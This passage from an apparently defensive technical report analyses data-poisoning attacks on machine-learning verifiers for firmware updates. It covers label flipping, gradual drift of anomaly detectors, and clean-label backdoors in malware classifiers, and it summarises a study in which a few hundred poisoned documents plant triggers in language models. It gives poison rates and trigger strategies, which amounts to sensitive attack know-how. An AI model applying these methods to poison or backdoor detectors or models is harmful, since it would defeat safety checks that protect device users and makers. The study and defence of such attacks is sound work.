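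Yang and colleagues submitted 30 modified harmless programs and 30 modified malicious ones to VirusTotal, along with the originals. For the harmless programs, the average number of engines reporting malware rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual threshold. For the malicious programs, it fell from 52.4 to 29.4, but a program with 29 detections would still be labeled malicious under any ordinary counting rule. False "legitimate" labels on VirusTotal are therefore possible, but this experiment did not demonstrate them.

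In the laboratory, the researchers got harmless files labelled malicious and malicious files labelled legitimate. They set up 13 antivirus engines and labelled a file legitimate only if all 13 judged it so. They then picked 60 targets, half harmless and half malicious, and added mislabelled near-copies of each to the training data of eight malware classifiers. With five copies per target, the classifiers misjudged 56% of the original targets on average. With 100 copies, they misjudged 92%, including 97% of the malicious ones. The 100 copies for each target made up 0.06% of the training set, and the copies for all 60 targets made up about 3.7%.

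On ordinary files, the classifiers' average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. When Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels, 98% of the targets were misjudged. Pooling verdicts from 13 engines lowered that share by only six percentage points.

These success rates assume that every planted file reaches the training set. Removing near-copies, rescanning files later or checking who submitted them could reduce the number that do, but Yang and colleagues leave those measures for future work. The results are also for Windows programs. Antivirus engines probably cover brake-controller firmware much less well, so a firmware maker would have less reason to rely on their verdicts, and an outsider would have less chance of influencing the maker's labels this way.

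### How much damage random label flips do

An insider with access to the training store can flip labels directly. Several experiments have measured the effect of random flips. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues trained a random forest on 11,607 Android apps, about half of them malicious. Aryal and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on Windows files from a collection of about 216,000. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test files.

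| Experiment and model | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anisetti and colleagues, random forest | 98.8% | 96.5% | 92.2% |
| Aryal and colleagues, nearest neighbour | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Aryal and colleagues, logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Aryal and colleagues, random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Aryal and colleagues, support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |

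The nearest-neighbour model gives a new file the label of the training files most similar to it, so a flipped label directly affects predictions for similar files. In a random forest, voting among the trees can cancel out some of the wrong labels. But the forest trained by Anisetti and colleagues also lost accuracy quickly at higher rates of label corruption, falling to 76% when 35% of labels were wrong. It was almost unaffected when they corrupted the features instead of the labels.

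The figures from Aryal and colleagues are less reliable. The team did little tuning, and several models fitted the training files almost perfectly but did badly on new files even before any poisoning. The support vector machine, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap, did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. Flipping more labels is unlikely to have helped, so the model was probably unstable.

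Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, report a far milder effect. Their support vector machine kept almost the same accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. This gives little reassurance about an update verifier, because their models sorted malware into seven families and no harmless files were involved. If 60% of a family's labels change at random, 40% are still correct and each of the six wrong labels gets only about 10%, so the correct label remains the most common. With only two labels, "legitimate" and "malicious", the correct one loses its majority when half the labels are wrong.

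An attacker who flips labels at random also needs access to many of them. Ten percent of the training set used by Anisetti and colleagues is more than 1,100 labels. An attacker who can choose which labels to flip may need far fewer.

### Which labels move the threshold

Suppose a maker has ten files and takes a single measurement from each. The five legitimate files measure 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the five malicious ones measure 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. The training program finds the cut-off that misclassifies the fewest files and places it halfway between the nearest measurements on either side. With the correct labels, the cut-off is 35 and no files are misclassified.

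Now an adversary flips two of the ten labels:

| Labels flipped | New cut-off | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 becomes "malicious", 60 becomes "legitimate" | 35 | None |
| 40 and 45 become "legitimate" | 47.5 | A malicious update at 42 is accepted |
| 25 and 30 become "malicious" | 22.5 | A legitimate update at 28 is rejected |

The flips at 10 and 60 have no effect because any cut-off that fit them would misclassify more of the other files. The flips near the cut-off move it without causing any apparent errors. If the maker's test files are labeled in the same corrupted way, no errors will appear in the test either.

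The example also shows why the direction of the flips matters. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022) compares random label flips with flips that target one class to make the model classify malicious samples as harmless. The targeted flips mainly reduce the share of malicious samples the model detects, so a maker that tracks only accuracy could overlook the damage.

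### When a verifier labels its own training data

Self-training reduces the expense of labelling by having a trained model label new files for its successor to learn from. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) used this approach to keep a Windows malware classifier up to date without any human labelling. The method removes labels that look unreliable before the next round of training, and it matched leading methods that had received correct labels for 300 of the new samples.

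A model's labeling mistakes can end up in the data used to train its next version. *ADAPT* (2025) describes this problem in malware detectors. As malware changes, the model assigns more wrong labels, and training on them reinforces the errors. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can happen without an adversary.

An update pipeline could create the same loop even if no one calls it self-training. The verifier accepts an update, the maker distributes it, and the archive stores it as a legitimate release. At the next retraining, the verifier learns to classify similar files as legitimate.

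In the ten-file example, suppose the adversary has flipped the labels at 40 and 45, so the cut-off is 47.5. Two malicious updates measuring 42 and 43 get through and enter the archive as "legitimate". Later the maker finds and corrects the two flipped labels. Of the 12 files now in the training set, a cut-off of 35 would misclassify the two labelled legitimate at 42 and 43, while a cut-off of 44 would misclassify only the malicious file at 40. Training therefore sets the cut-off at 44, and the verifier still accepts a malicious update at 42 after the correction.

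To break the loop, the maker needs labels that don't depend on the verifier's verdict, such as those from an analyst's review or an investigation of how the update behaved. It also needs to find the files that got through while the model was poisoned. Time alone doesn't solve the problem, because a malicious update that waits for a command may behave normally for months.

Rejections can also reinforce themselves. If the verifier blocks a legitimate update, no device installs it, so there is no evidence from the field that it was harmless. Unless someone reviews the decision, the file may enter the next training set labeled "malicious".

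### How poisoning can block a safety fix

Attacks that cause false rejection are older than these experiments. Cinà and colleagues open *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* with an example that dates back to work from 2008. A dishonest company floods someone with spam that contains a competitor's name. The spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and starts to discard the competitor's genuine messages. This is clean-label poisoning, because the messages really are spam and are labeled correctly.

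Yang and colleagues tested false rejection on the main scanning process of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With labels from the 13 engines, five mislabelled copies were enough to make six of the eight classifiers classify the genuine program as malicious. With 100 copies, all eight did. If a classifier poisoned this way controlled updates, it could block the security software.

A safety fix for a brake controller would be a harder target, because it doesn't exist yet when the adversary prepares the poison. But a fix often changes only a small part of the firmware, so it may closely resemble the previous release. If altered copies of that release entered the training set labeled "malicious", the verifier might learn to reject anything similar, including the fix. In the ten-file example, the flipped labels at 25 and 30 cause the verifier to reject a fix that measures 28. Nobody has tested this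 on firmware, and a verifier that relies mainly on the changes between releases might behave differently.

The maker's code signature offers partial protection. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that modifying an app invalidates its original signature, so a maker could recognise altered copies of its products and keep them out of the training set. The maker shouldn't rely on the label to reveal the problem, because "malicious" is a reasonable label for a tampered copy of brake firmware. Training on that copy can still do harm if the features don't include whether the signature is valid, because the copy may look almost the same as the genuine fix and the model may learn to classify both as malicious.

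A blocked fix leaves devices vulnerable and may prompt the maker to raise the threshold. Any malicious update that scores between the old and new thresholds will then get through.

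## Gradual poisoning of detectors that learn from past updates

A maker with no malicious updates to train on can still build an anomaly detector, which learns what normal releases look like and rejects anything too different. The detector has to keep learning because normal releases change over time. An adversary can exploit this by getting slightly unusual but harmless samples accepted, gradually shifting what the detector treats as normal until it accepts a malicious update.

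### How accepted samples move the centre

A simple detector of this kind stores the average features of past accepted releases, called the centre, and rejects any release further than a fixed radius *r* from it. The same method works on what devices report after an update, such as their processor load and network connections. The centre is then the average of past reports, and the detector raises an alarm when a new report is too far from it.

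Suppose the detector uses one measurement, with a centre of 20 and an *r* of 10, so it accepts anything from 10 to 30. A malicious update measures 50. To get it accepted, the adversary has to move the centre to 40, a shift of 2*r*. The detector rejects planted samples above 30 and doesn't learn from them, so a sample at exactly 30 pulls the centre up the most. This raises the upper limit too, so the next planted sample can be slightly higher.

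The size of each step depends on how much weight a new sample gets. If every new sample has the same weight, 1/*n*, then

new centre = old centre + (sample − old centre) / *n*

A sample at the limit lies a distance *r* from the centre and moves the centre by *r*/*n*, so *i* planted samples move it by at most *i* · *r*/*n*.

The detector could instead average its whole history. If it starts with *n* legitimate samples, the first planted sample has weight 1/(*n* + 1), the next 1/(*n* + 2), and so on:

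shift = *r* · [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≤ *r* · ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

For large *n* the two sides are almost equal. With *n* = 1,000, the adversary needs roughly this many samples:

| Shift of the centre | Samples needed, fixed weight | Samples needed, whole history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1*r* | 100 | 105 |
| 0.5*r* | 500 | 650 |
| 1*r* | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 2*r* | 2,000 | 6,400 |
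| 3*r* | 3,000 | 19,100 |

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove both formulas for any number of features. They assume that the detector starts from clean data and that the adversary knows how the detector works, supplies every new sample, and cannot change existing ones. They keep *r* fixed because the adversary could also poison a radius learned from the data.

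Averaging the whole history makes large shifts much harder, but it also slows the detector's response to real change. Suppose the maker's software changes permanently, but by little enough that the detector still accepts it. With *n* = 1,000, the centre covers 90% of the distance to the new normal after about 2,300 releases if the weights are fixed, and after 9,000 if the whole history is averaged.

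A long memory hardly helps against small shifts. Kloft and Laskov tested a detector of web requests against 20 known exploits, which lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the limit. At *n* = 1,000, a shift of 0.18*r* takes 180 samples with fixed weights and about 197 with the whole history.

They also tested a detector that stores 250 samples and, for each new one, discards the stored sample most similar to it. In their simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of planted samples, even though this rule might be expected to preserve variety and so resist the attack. The centre moved faster when there were more features. On the web requests, the attacks succeeded after about 5 to 88 planted samples.

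The exact numbers apply only to detectors that measure distance from a centre. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, estimates the minimum number of samples needed to poison three other methods, including one that draws a more flexible boundary around normal data.

### The share of samples that the adversary controls

In practice, legitimate samples keep arriving and pull the centre back. Suppose the adversary supplies a share ν of new samples and the legitimate ones still average out at the original centre. Once the centre has shifted by *D*, each planted sample pushes it forward by *r*/*n* and each legitimate one pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two effects balance when

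ν · *r* = (1 − ν) · *D*, or *D* = *r* · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the samples can therefore shift the centre by only about 0.11*r* on average, however long the attack lasts. Shifting it by 2*r* would require two thirds of the samples.

Kloft and Laskov checked this limit on web traffic recorded over ten days at a German research institute. Depending on the exploit, the adversary needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the exploit furthest from normal traffic, a simulated attack succeeded when the adversary supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

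The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting legitimate samples. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the radius on the far side, so the detector stops learning from them and the pull back towards the original centre weakens. To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-alarm rate and, if it passes a set level, halting the learning and restoring a safe earlier state. With a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.5%, their formula limits an adversary with a 10% share to about 0.117*r*, close to the original 0.111*r*.

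In an update verifier, false alarms after a change of compiler or chip may trigger this safeguard and halt learning just when the detector needs it.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

The best-known experiments on slow poisoning concern network traffic. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The detector learned the four main patterns in how traffic rises and falls together across the network's links, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. An adversary who wanted to flood a victim later without being noticed first added irregular extra traffic along the route the flood would take, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal.

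With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the route during one week of training doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. In a slower version, the adversary increased the extra traffic over three weeks, raising volume by only 5% from one week to the next, and then had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

In *Antidote (2009)*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues call gradual poisoning "Boiling Frog". Their detector retrained every week after removing any anomalies it had found in the past week's data. This cleaning is of limited use against a gradual attack, because each week's poison raises the level at which the next week's poison looks unusual.

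Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, looks for the patterns with the greatest spread, as the original method does, but measures spread using medians instead of variance because a few extreme values affect medians much less. It also uses a different alarm threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the new detector performed about as well as the old one on clean data and that poisoning had little effect on it. However, a median does not protect against an adversary who supplies most of the data.

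### Few releases, many device reports

An adversary faces different obstacles depending on whether the detector learns from releases or from device reports. These estimates apply the formulas above to update pipelines, where nobody seems to have tested them.

If a maker issues 20 releases a year and the detector gives each new release a weight of 1/20, one planted release moves the centre by at most 0.05*r*. A shift of 2*r* therefore takes at least 40 planted releases in a row, or two years. But an intruder in the maker's build system could alter every release, leaving no legitimate ones to pull the centre back.

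The false-alarm safeguard doesn't work well here either, because 20 releases are far too few to measure a rate of 0.5%. The maker could instead run each retrained detector on an archive of past releases and investigate when the detector rejects a release that its predecessor accepted.

Telemetry from a fleet gives the adversary many more chances to plant samples, but it also gives the detector many more honest ones. If 100,000 cars each send one report a day and the adversary controls 100 of them, the adversary's share is 0.1% and the centre shifts by about 0.001*r*. This protection disappears if the adversary can send reports in a burst. Suppose the detector uses *n* = 1,000 and updates after every report. If each of the 100 cars sends 20 false reports within a minute, the detector receives 2,000 planted reports and only about 70 honest ones, and the centre moves by almost 2*r*. The maker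 can prevent this by counting only one report per car per day and updating the centre once a day. Kloft and Laskov also suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, so the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it.

Of the detectors that have been tested, those for industrial plants are the most similar to detectors for fleet telemetry, since they learn from sensor readings and often retrain on them. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) studied how an adversary can poison them through corrupted sensors. The evidence is mixed, however, as *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) suggests that neural-network detectors of physical processes resist poisoning better than models in other fields.

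### Retraining on the most unusual files

A detector that learns only from what it accepts forces the adversary to poison it gradually. By contrast, *Trident (2026)* reports that malware classifiers are usually retrained on new samples that experts label periodically, often choosing files that look unlike the training data. An adversary can then submit a clearly unusual file, as long as it fools the expert.

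*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested this arrangement on Android and Windows files. The defender uses a malware classifier and a drift detector, a second model that finds files unlike the training data. Analysts inspect the most unusual new files (500 in most experiments), so the adversary's malware must fool the classifier and also avoid being selected for inspection.

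In Yang, Lie and Papernot's experiments, the adversary knows 10% of the training files and plants correctly labelled harmless programs, all of them altered in the same way. The defender adds the most unusual of these programs to the training set and retrains both the classifier and the drift detector. In some cases, an attack that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the drift detector. The set-up favours the adversary because the adversary supplies every file added at retraining. The experiments cover only one retraining, so they don't measure how poison builds up over many rounds.

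CADE, one of the two drift detectors they tested, measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class and compares that distance with the median distance of the training files, not with a fixed radius. Retraining can therefore change both the centre and the median, a weakness that Kloft and Laskov avoided by fixing the radius *r*.

### Frozen references, limits on change and older models

The surest way to prevent gradual poisoning is to freeze the detector's reference set, using only carefully reviewed releases. The detector then can't drift, but it goes out of date. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems (2020)* cites a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times from the same industrial testbed. The industrial process had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

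A compromise is to retrain only when the data have changed noticeably. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models (2026)* compares this approach with retraining at regular intervals and with never retraining, but the comparison includes no adversary. Retraining less often would give an adversary fewer opportunities to poison the detector, although planted samples could also trigger retraining.

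The maker could also limit how far the centre may move at each retraining. With monthly retraining and a limit of 0.1*r*, a shift of 2*r* takes at least 20 months. Such a limit delays a patient adversary but does not stop them, and in the Abilene experiment a limit above 5% a week would not have affected the slow attack. The detector would also still reject legitimate releases that change abruptly. In the example with a centre of 20, if a new compiler moved every release to 45, the detector would reject them all and never learn from them, even though it would follow an adversary who moved to 45 in small steps.

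Comparing the current detector with a much older one can reveal a series of small shifts. After a year of monthly shifts of 0.1*r* in the same direction, the centre is 1.2*r* from where it started, although no single month looks suspicious. The old detector can also screen new training data. Kloft and Laskov warn that an adversary who knows the older models can design samples that all of them accept. But if the detector has a centre and a fixed radius *r*, the old model still limits the damage. If every training sample must lie within *r* of the old centre, their average, the new centre, must too. In the example, the centre could reach 30 and the detector would accept updates up to 40, but never the malicious one at 50.

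This works only if the old model dates from before the attack and stays fixed. If the maker replaces it every few months with a recent version, the poisoned updates gradually shift it too. But if the maker never replaces it, legitimate releases that have changed too much can't enter the training set. Someone therefore has to decide when to replace the old model and check that the change in releases has a known cause, such as a new compiler.

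With 20 releases a year, a maker could have engineers review each new reference. A reference for fleet telemetry is harder to verify because any update may legitimately change how devices behave, so the maker would need a new reference just when a malicious update could be arriving. It could record normal behaviour on its own test devices before release, but malicious code that waits for a command could go undetected there.

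## Backdoors planted through correctly labelled samples

Gradual poisoning changes what a detector accepts in general, so comparing the detector with an older copy can reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find this way because the verdict changes only for files that contain the trigger. An adversary may be able to plant one without false labels, by supplying harmless files that contain the trigger and are correctly labelled "legitimate".

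### What the adversary wants from the model

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, define the objective by comparing a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data. For an ordinary file *x*, and a malicious file *m* to which the adversary has added a trigger *t*, the adversary wants three things to hold:

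poisoned(*x*) = clean(*x*)

clean(*m* + *t*) = malicious

poisoned(*m* + *t*) = legitimate

The first line, which holds only approximately in practice, keeps the attack hidden from ordinary tests. The second separates a backdoor from evasion, because if the trigger alone fooled the clean model, the adversary would not need to poison the training data. The third is what the adversary gains. A backdoor takes more initial work than evasion, but the adversary can then reuse one trigger in many malicious files.

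### Why harmless files are enough

According to Severi and colleagues, the effect arises because the planted files form a dense group of legitimate samples that share the trigger, and training moves the model's boundary to fit that group. The boundary moves most easily where there are few other files or where the model's confidence was already low.

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 malicious updates, and a certain harmless pattern occurs in two of each. A simple classifier computes the odds that a new file is malicious:

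odds = *E* × *M* / *L*

*E* is the evidence from all the new file's other features. *M* and *L* are the numbers of malicious and legitimate training files that match the new file on the pattern. Two files match if both have the pattern or both lack it. The classifier rejects a file if the odds are above 1.

For example, a malicious update's other features might be 20 times as common in malicious files as in legitimate ones, so *E* is 20. The adversary plants 98 harmless files that have the pattern and are otherwise typical of legitimate updates.

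| Malicious update | Odds before poisoning | Odds after poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the pattern | 20 × 2/2 = 20, rejected | 20 × 2/100 = 0.4, accepted |
| Without the pattern | 20 × 998/998 = 20, rejected | 20 × 998/998 = 20, rejected |

The poison rate is 98 in 2,098, or 4.7%, and the odds for files without the pattern haven't changed. Every label is correct, and nearly all training files with the pattern are legitimate. The classifier fails only because the adversary can put the same pattern into a malicious file.

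This classifier always counts the pattern as evidence. A decision tree or neural network may give the pattern little weight, because it can already classify the planted files as harmless from their other features. That makes clean-label backdoors harder to plant than backdoors that use false labels.

### Tests on Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps

Severi and colleagues studied a scenario in which a security company buys labelled files from a public platform and trains a malware classifier in-house. The adversary can submit harmless files to the platform but cannot choose labels or interfere with training. The adversary knows which features the classifier uses and, in the easiest version of the attack, also knows the model and all the training data.

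Most of the experiments used EMBER, a public collection of features from Windows programs. Its training set has 600,000 labelled samples, half of them malicious, with 2,351 features each. The researchers attacked a neural network and LightGBM, a program for building boosted decision trees. They measured the percentage of trigger-carrying malware that the poisoned model still detected, counting only malware that the clean model had detected. The success rates below are 100% minus that percentage.

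When the attacker had full control over the features, the most effective eight-feature trigger made the boosted trees accept 69% of the malware at a poison rate of 0.25%, or 1,500 files. At a poison rate of 1%, they accepted 97%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and false alarms hardly increased.

The neural network was more resistant, and adding more poison did not always make the attack more successful. With one 16-feature trigger, raising the poison rate from 0.5% to 2% lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to 49%. Enlarging the trigger strengthened the attack more reliably.

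An attacker can't realistically control every feature, because a real program has to keep working after the change. Severi and colleagues found only 17 features that they could set reliably in arbitrary Windows programs. The table compares triggers of 16 freely chosen features with triggers restricted to those 17, all at a poison rate of 1%. Some triggers used values that are rare in the training data, and others used combinations common among legitimate programs so that they would blend in.

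| Trigger | Features the adversary can alter | Success, boosted trees | Success, neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare values | Any | 99.8% | 66% |
| Rare values | Only the 17 | 41% | 59% |
| Blends in | Any | 99.9% | 89% |
| Blends in | Only the 17 | 17% | 15% |

The restricted figures come from the attacks that the team later used to test defences. The trigger that blends in lost most of its effect, but it was also the hardest for those defences to remove. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) is about this trade-off between effectiveness and detectability. More poison can make up for some of the loss. At 2% poison, the restricted attack on the boosted trees did about as well as the unrestricted one at 1%.

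Limiting what the adversary knew mattered less than limiting which features could be altered. An adversary who could alter only the 17 features and had to design the trigger on a different model still got 45% of the malware past the boosted trees and 43% past the neural network. One who could only query the boosted trees got 55% past them. The same type of trigger achieved 44% in the defence tests, where the adversary had full knowledge, so gaps of ten points between these experiments probably mean little.

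The weakest adversary had only the 17 features, a fifth of the training data, a different model and a trigger that blends in. It got about 11% of the malware past the boosted trees at a poison rate of 1%, and about 40% at a rate of 4%.

The attack also worked on two other file types, with triggers limited to changes that can be made to real files. On Contagio, a collection of 10,000 PDF files, a random forest accepted 79% of the malware carrying the trigger at a poison rate of 1.5%, although results varied a lot at lower rates. On Drebin, a collection of about 129,000 Android apps, a linear model accepted 57% of such malware at a poison rate of 2%.

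### Hiding one malicious file

An adversary who attacks an update pipeline may have only one malicious file to deliver. *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack meant to make the classifier accept one chosen malware file when it carries the trigger, while still detecting the rest of that file's family (a group of malicious programs with a common origin). The later *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack (2023) is also selective.

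The attack is harder to notice because it aims to get only one marked file through. Shapira and colleagues also poisoned classifiers against whole families. With boosted trees, poisoning 1% of the training set cut detection of a targeted family from 95% to 47%. A maker who tests a few samples from every family would notice that drop, but the same test would show nothing unusual if the classifier missed only the marked file.

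As in the previous experiments, the adversary submits harmless files containing the trigger to public sources but doesn't control their labels. The team ran the attack on EMBER against 23,400 malware samples from 234 families, one at a time, and recorded how much poison it took to push detection below a given level.

| Highest detection rate of the chosen files | Poison rate, boosted trees | Poison rate, neural network |
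| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

The attack needed roughly 45,000 to 52,000 planted files in a training set of 600,000 to succeed completely. With that many planted files, accuracy on clean files fell by about 0.8 percentage points, a small drop that could still be noticeable on a test set of 200,000 files. At a poison rate of 8%, the poisoned models also accepted several marked copies of the WannaCry ransomware.

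Shapira and colleagues report that their attack beat the earlier one by 16% at a poison rate of 4% when both could make only changes that real files allow. Their definition of success compares the unmarked file under the clean model with the marked file under the poisoned model. It doesn't require the clean model to detect the marked file, so some of the effect could in principle be plain evasion. But detection kept falling as they added poison, so the poisoning clearly contributed.

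A complete attack on a commercial training set would need an estimated few million files. Someone with a large network of hijacked computers might upload that many. Alternatively, the adversary could contribute code containing the trigger to a popular open-source library, and other developers would then spread it in their own harmless programs, though nobody tested this route. The adversary couldn't choose which programs carried the trigger, and in the experiments randomly chosen files worked less well than files similar to the target.

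### Making harmless files harder to classify

Clean-label poisoning is difficult because a model can usually recognise the planted files as legitimate without using the trigger. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by altering harmless programs so that the detector scored them as more like malware, and then adding the trigger. The label "legitimate" was still correct, but the programs' other features now suggested malware, so the trigger became the most useful feature for predicting that label.

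The adversary in this scenario can submit files and query the detector for its scores before the next update. The defender then fine-tunes the detector, training the existing model further on newly collected files. The experiments used 32,000 Windows programs for fine-tuning, so a poison rate of 1% is 320 files. The two detectors, MalConv and MalConvGCG, are neural networks that read a program's raw bytes.

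The table shows the share of trigger-carrying malware that each detector accepted, averaged over five runs. The two figures in the right-hand column are for two ways of inserting the alterations.

| Detector and poison rate | Trigger only | With altered programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv, 1% | 5% | 73% and 65% |
| MalConv, 10% | 31% | 73% and 77% |
| MalConvGCG, 1% | 10% | 14% and 14% |
| MalConvGCG, 10% | 27% | 46% and 38% |

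Against MalConv, the gain at 1% is large, although runs varied by about 20 percentage points. Xin and colleagues report this as a success rate above 90%, which fits their best runs but not the average. Against MalConvGCG, the gain at 1% is smaller than the variation between runs. The gain became large only when they combined the method with a stronger trigger from earlier work, which raised the success rate from 65% to over 99%. They don't report how much the runs varied for that combination.

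Using ten times as many poisoned files barely improved the attack on MalConv. The researchers planted their most malware-like programs first, so the extra files were probably less effective. Accuracy on files without the backdoor trigger fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in every case.

Altering the programs rarely changed their labels. The researchers submitted 200 altered programs to VirusTotal, which returned an average of about one detection for every two programs, and only 1% of the programs had five or more. The evidence that the altered programs still work is weaker, because the researchers checked 1,000 files of each type for a valid structure but didn't run them.

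An update verifier would be harder to attack if only the maker could see its scores. But fine-tuning on small batches of new files would give each planted file more influence, since two planted files make up 1% of a batch of 200.

### Whether the share or the number matters

A maker may not be able to dilute an attack by collecting more clean data, although stating all these results as poison rates suggests that it could. The best evidence against dilution comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

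Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

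The attack succeeded on every model with 250 poisoned documents and on none with 100. It was no weaker on the largest model, where 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, than on the smallest, where their share was more than 20 times larger, at 0.0035%.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples so that it would answer in German after a trigger. In all three cases, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

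The required number of poisoned samples ranged from 20 to 90 when the researchers changed how strongly each training sample adjusts the model. In another experiment, a long stretch of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned samples reduced the success rate almost to zero. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour.

Each poisoned document in these experiments showed the model exactly what the adversary wanted, the trigger followed by gibberish. The equivalent for an update verifier would be a malicious file that contains the trigger and is falsely labelled "legitimate". In a clean-label attack on a classifier, the training set contains no such example, so the model has to learn from harmless files that the trigger indicates a legitimate file, then extend that rule to malicious ones.

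Poisoning a large share of the target class doesn't guarantee that a clean-label attack will succeed. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two clean-label attacks developed for image classifiers succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time, even though 10% of the samples in the target class were poisoned.

The three malware experiments cannot settle the question either. Each varied the number of poisoned samples in a training set of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned samples rose together.

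The simple classifier from the start of this section suggests why both answers could be right. To get the malicious update accepted, the adversary needs more than 20 legitimate files with the pattern for every malicious one. With two of each in the clean data, 39 planted files are enough. Now let the clean training set grow tenfold:

- If the pattern is an ordinary one, it will now occur in about 20 malicious and 20 legitimate files, and the adversary needs 381 planted files. The required share stays about the same.
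- If the pattern is so rare that it still occurs in only two of each, 39 planted files are still enough. The required number stays the same.

A trigger phrase that rarely appears in normal text is like the rare pattern, which may partly explain why extra clean text didn't protect the language models. By the same reasoning, more clean data should help a maker more against triggers that resemble normal data than against unusual ones.

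This reasoning comes from a toy model, and real classifiers may behave differently. A maker could test its own verifier by planting the same number of harmless marked files in training sets of different sizes. Until someone publishes such a test, makers have no basis for treating 250 files as a threshold for classifiers or for assuming that a low poison rate is safe.

### What an attack on an update pipeline would still require

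Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting any of their data into a training set, more than how many samples they can add. In an update pipeline, the trigger also has to survive the build, and the malicious update needs a valid signature. None of the experiments above tested these steps on firmware, so what follows is inference.

The adversary has to get the planted files into the training set with the label "legitimate". This is hardest if the verifier learns only from the maker's own releases, because the adversary then needs access to code that goes into them. At 20 releases a year, planting even the 39 files of the toy example could take years.

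A maker might create the same weakness without any adversary if it trains a verifier on its own releases as the legitimate files and malware from public collections as the malicious ones. The maker's compiler, libraries and file layout would then appear in every legitimate file and hardly any malicious one, so the model may learn to treat them as proof of legitimacy. A malicious update built in the maker's environment would have these features too. Adding malicious samples built with the maker's process to the training data would reduce the problem.

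**Keeping the trigger intact.** In the Windows experiments, the researchers edited finished programs. Someone who tampers with source code has less control over the finished program, because a compiler rearranges code and may drop unused parts, and packaging may compress what remains. The trigger also has to appear in the same form in the planted files and in the malicious update, which the maker may build months later with different tools.

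Severi and colleagues tried to add each of two triggers to 100 finished malicious programs, 93 of which had behaved maliciously in an isolated test environment beforehand. Only 47 could be modified to carry one trigger and still behave maliciously, and only 44 to carry the other. An adversary who writes the malicious update can adapt it to the trigger, but a controller's limited memory leaves less room for additions to firmware.

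If devices check signatures correctly, the adversary must either add the trigger before the maker signs the update or control a signing key. An adversary who can't get an update signed can't use a backdoor in the verifier.

Such a backdoor would be useful to an intruder like the one at DAEMON Tools, who tampered with files before the developer signed them. In such a case, the verifier is the main remaining defence. The same intruder could also be well placed to poison the verifier, because access to the build environment might let them add a harmless pattern to several releases that the maker then signs and archives as legitimate. They would have to stay undetected until the maker retrained the verifier on those releases, and then use the trigger before later training on clean data weakened the backdoor.

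## Screening training data for poison

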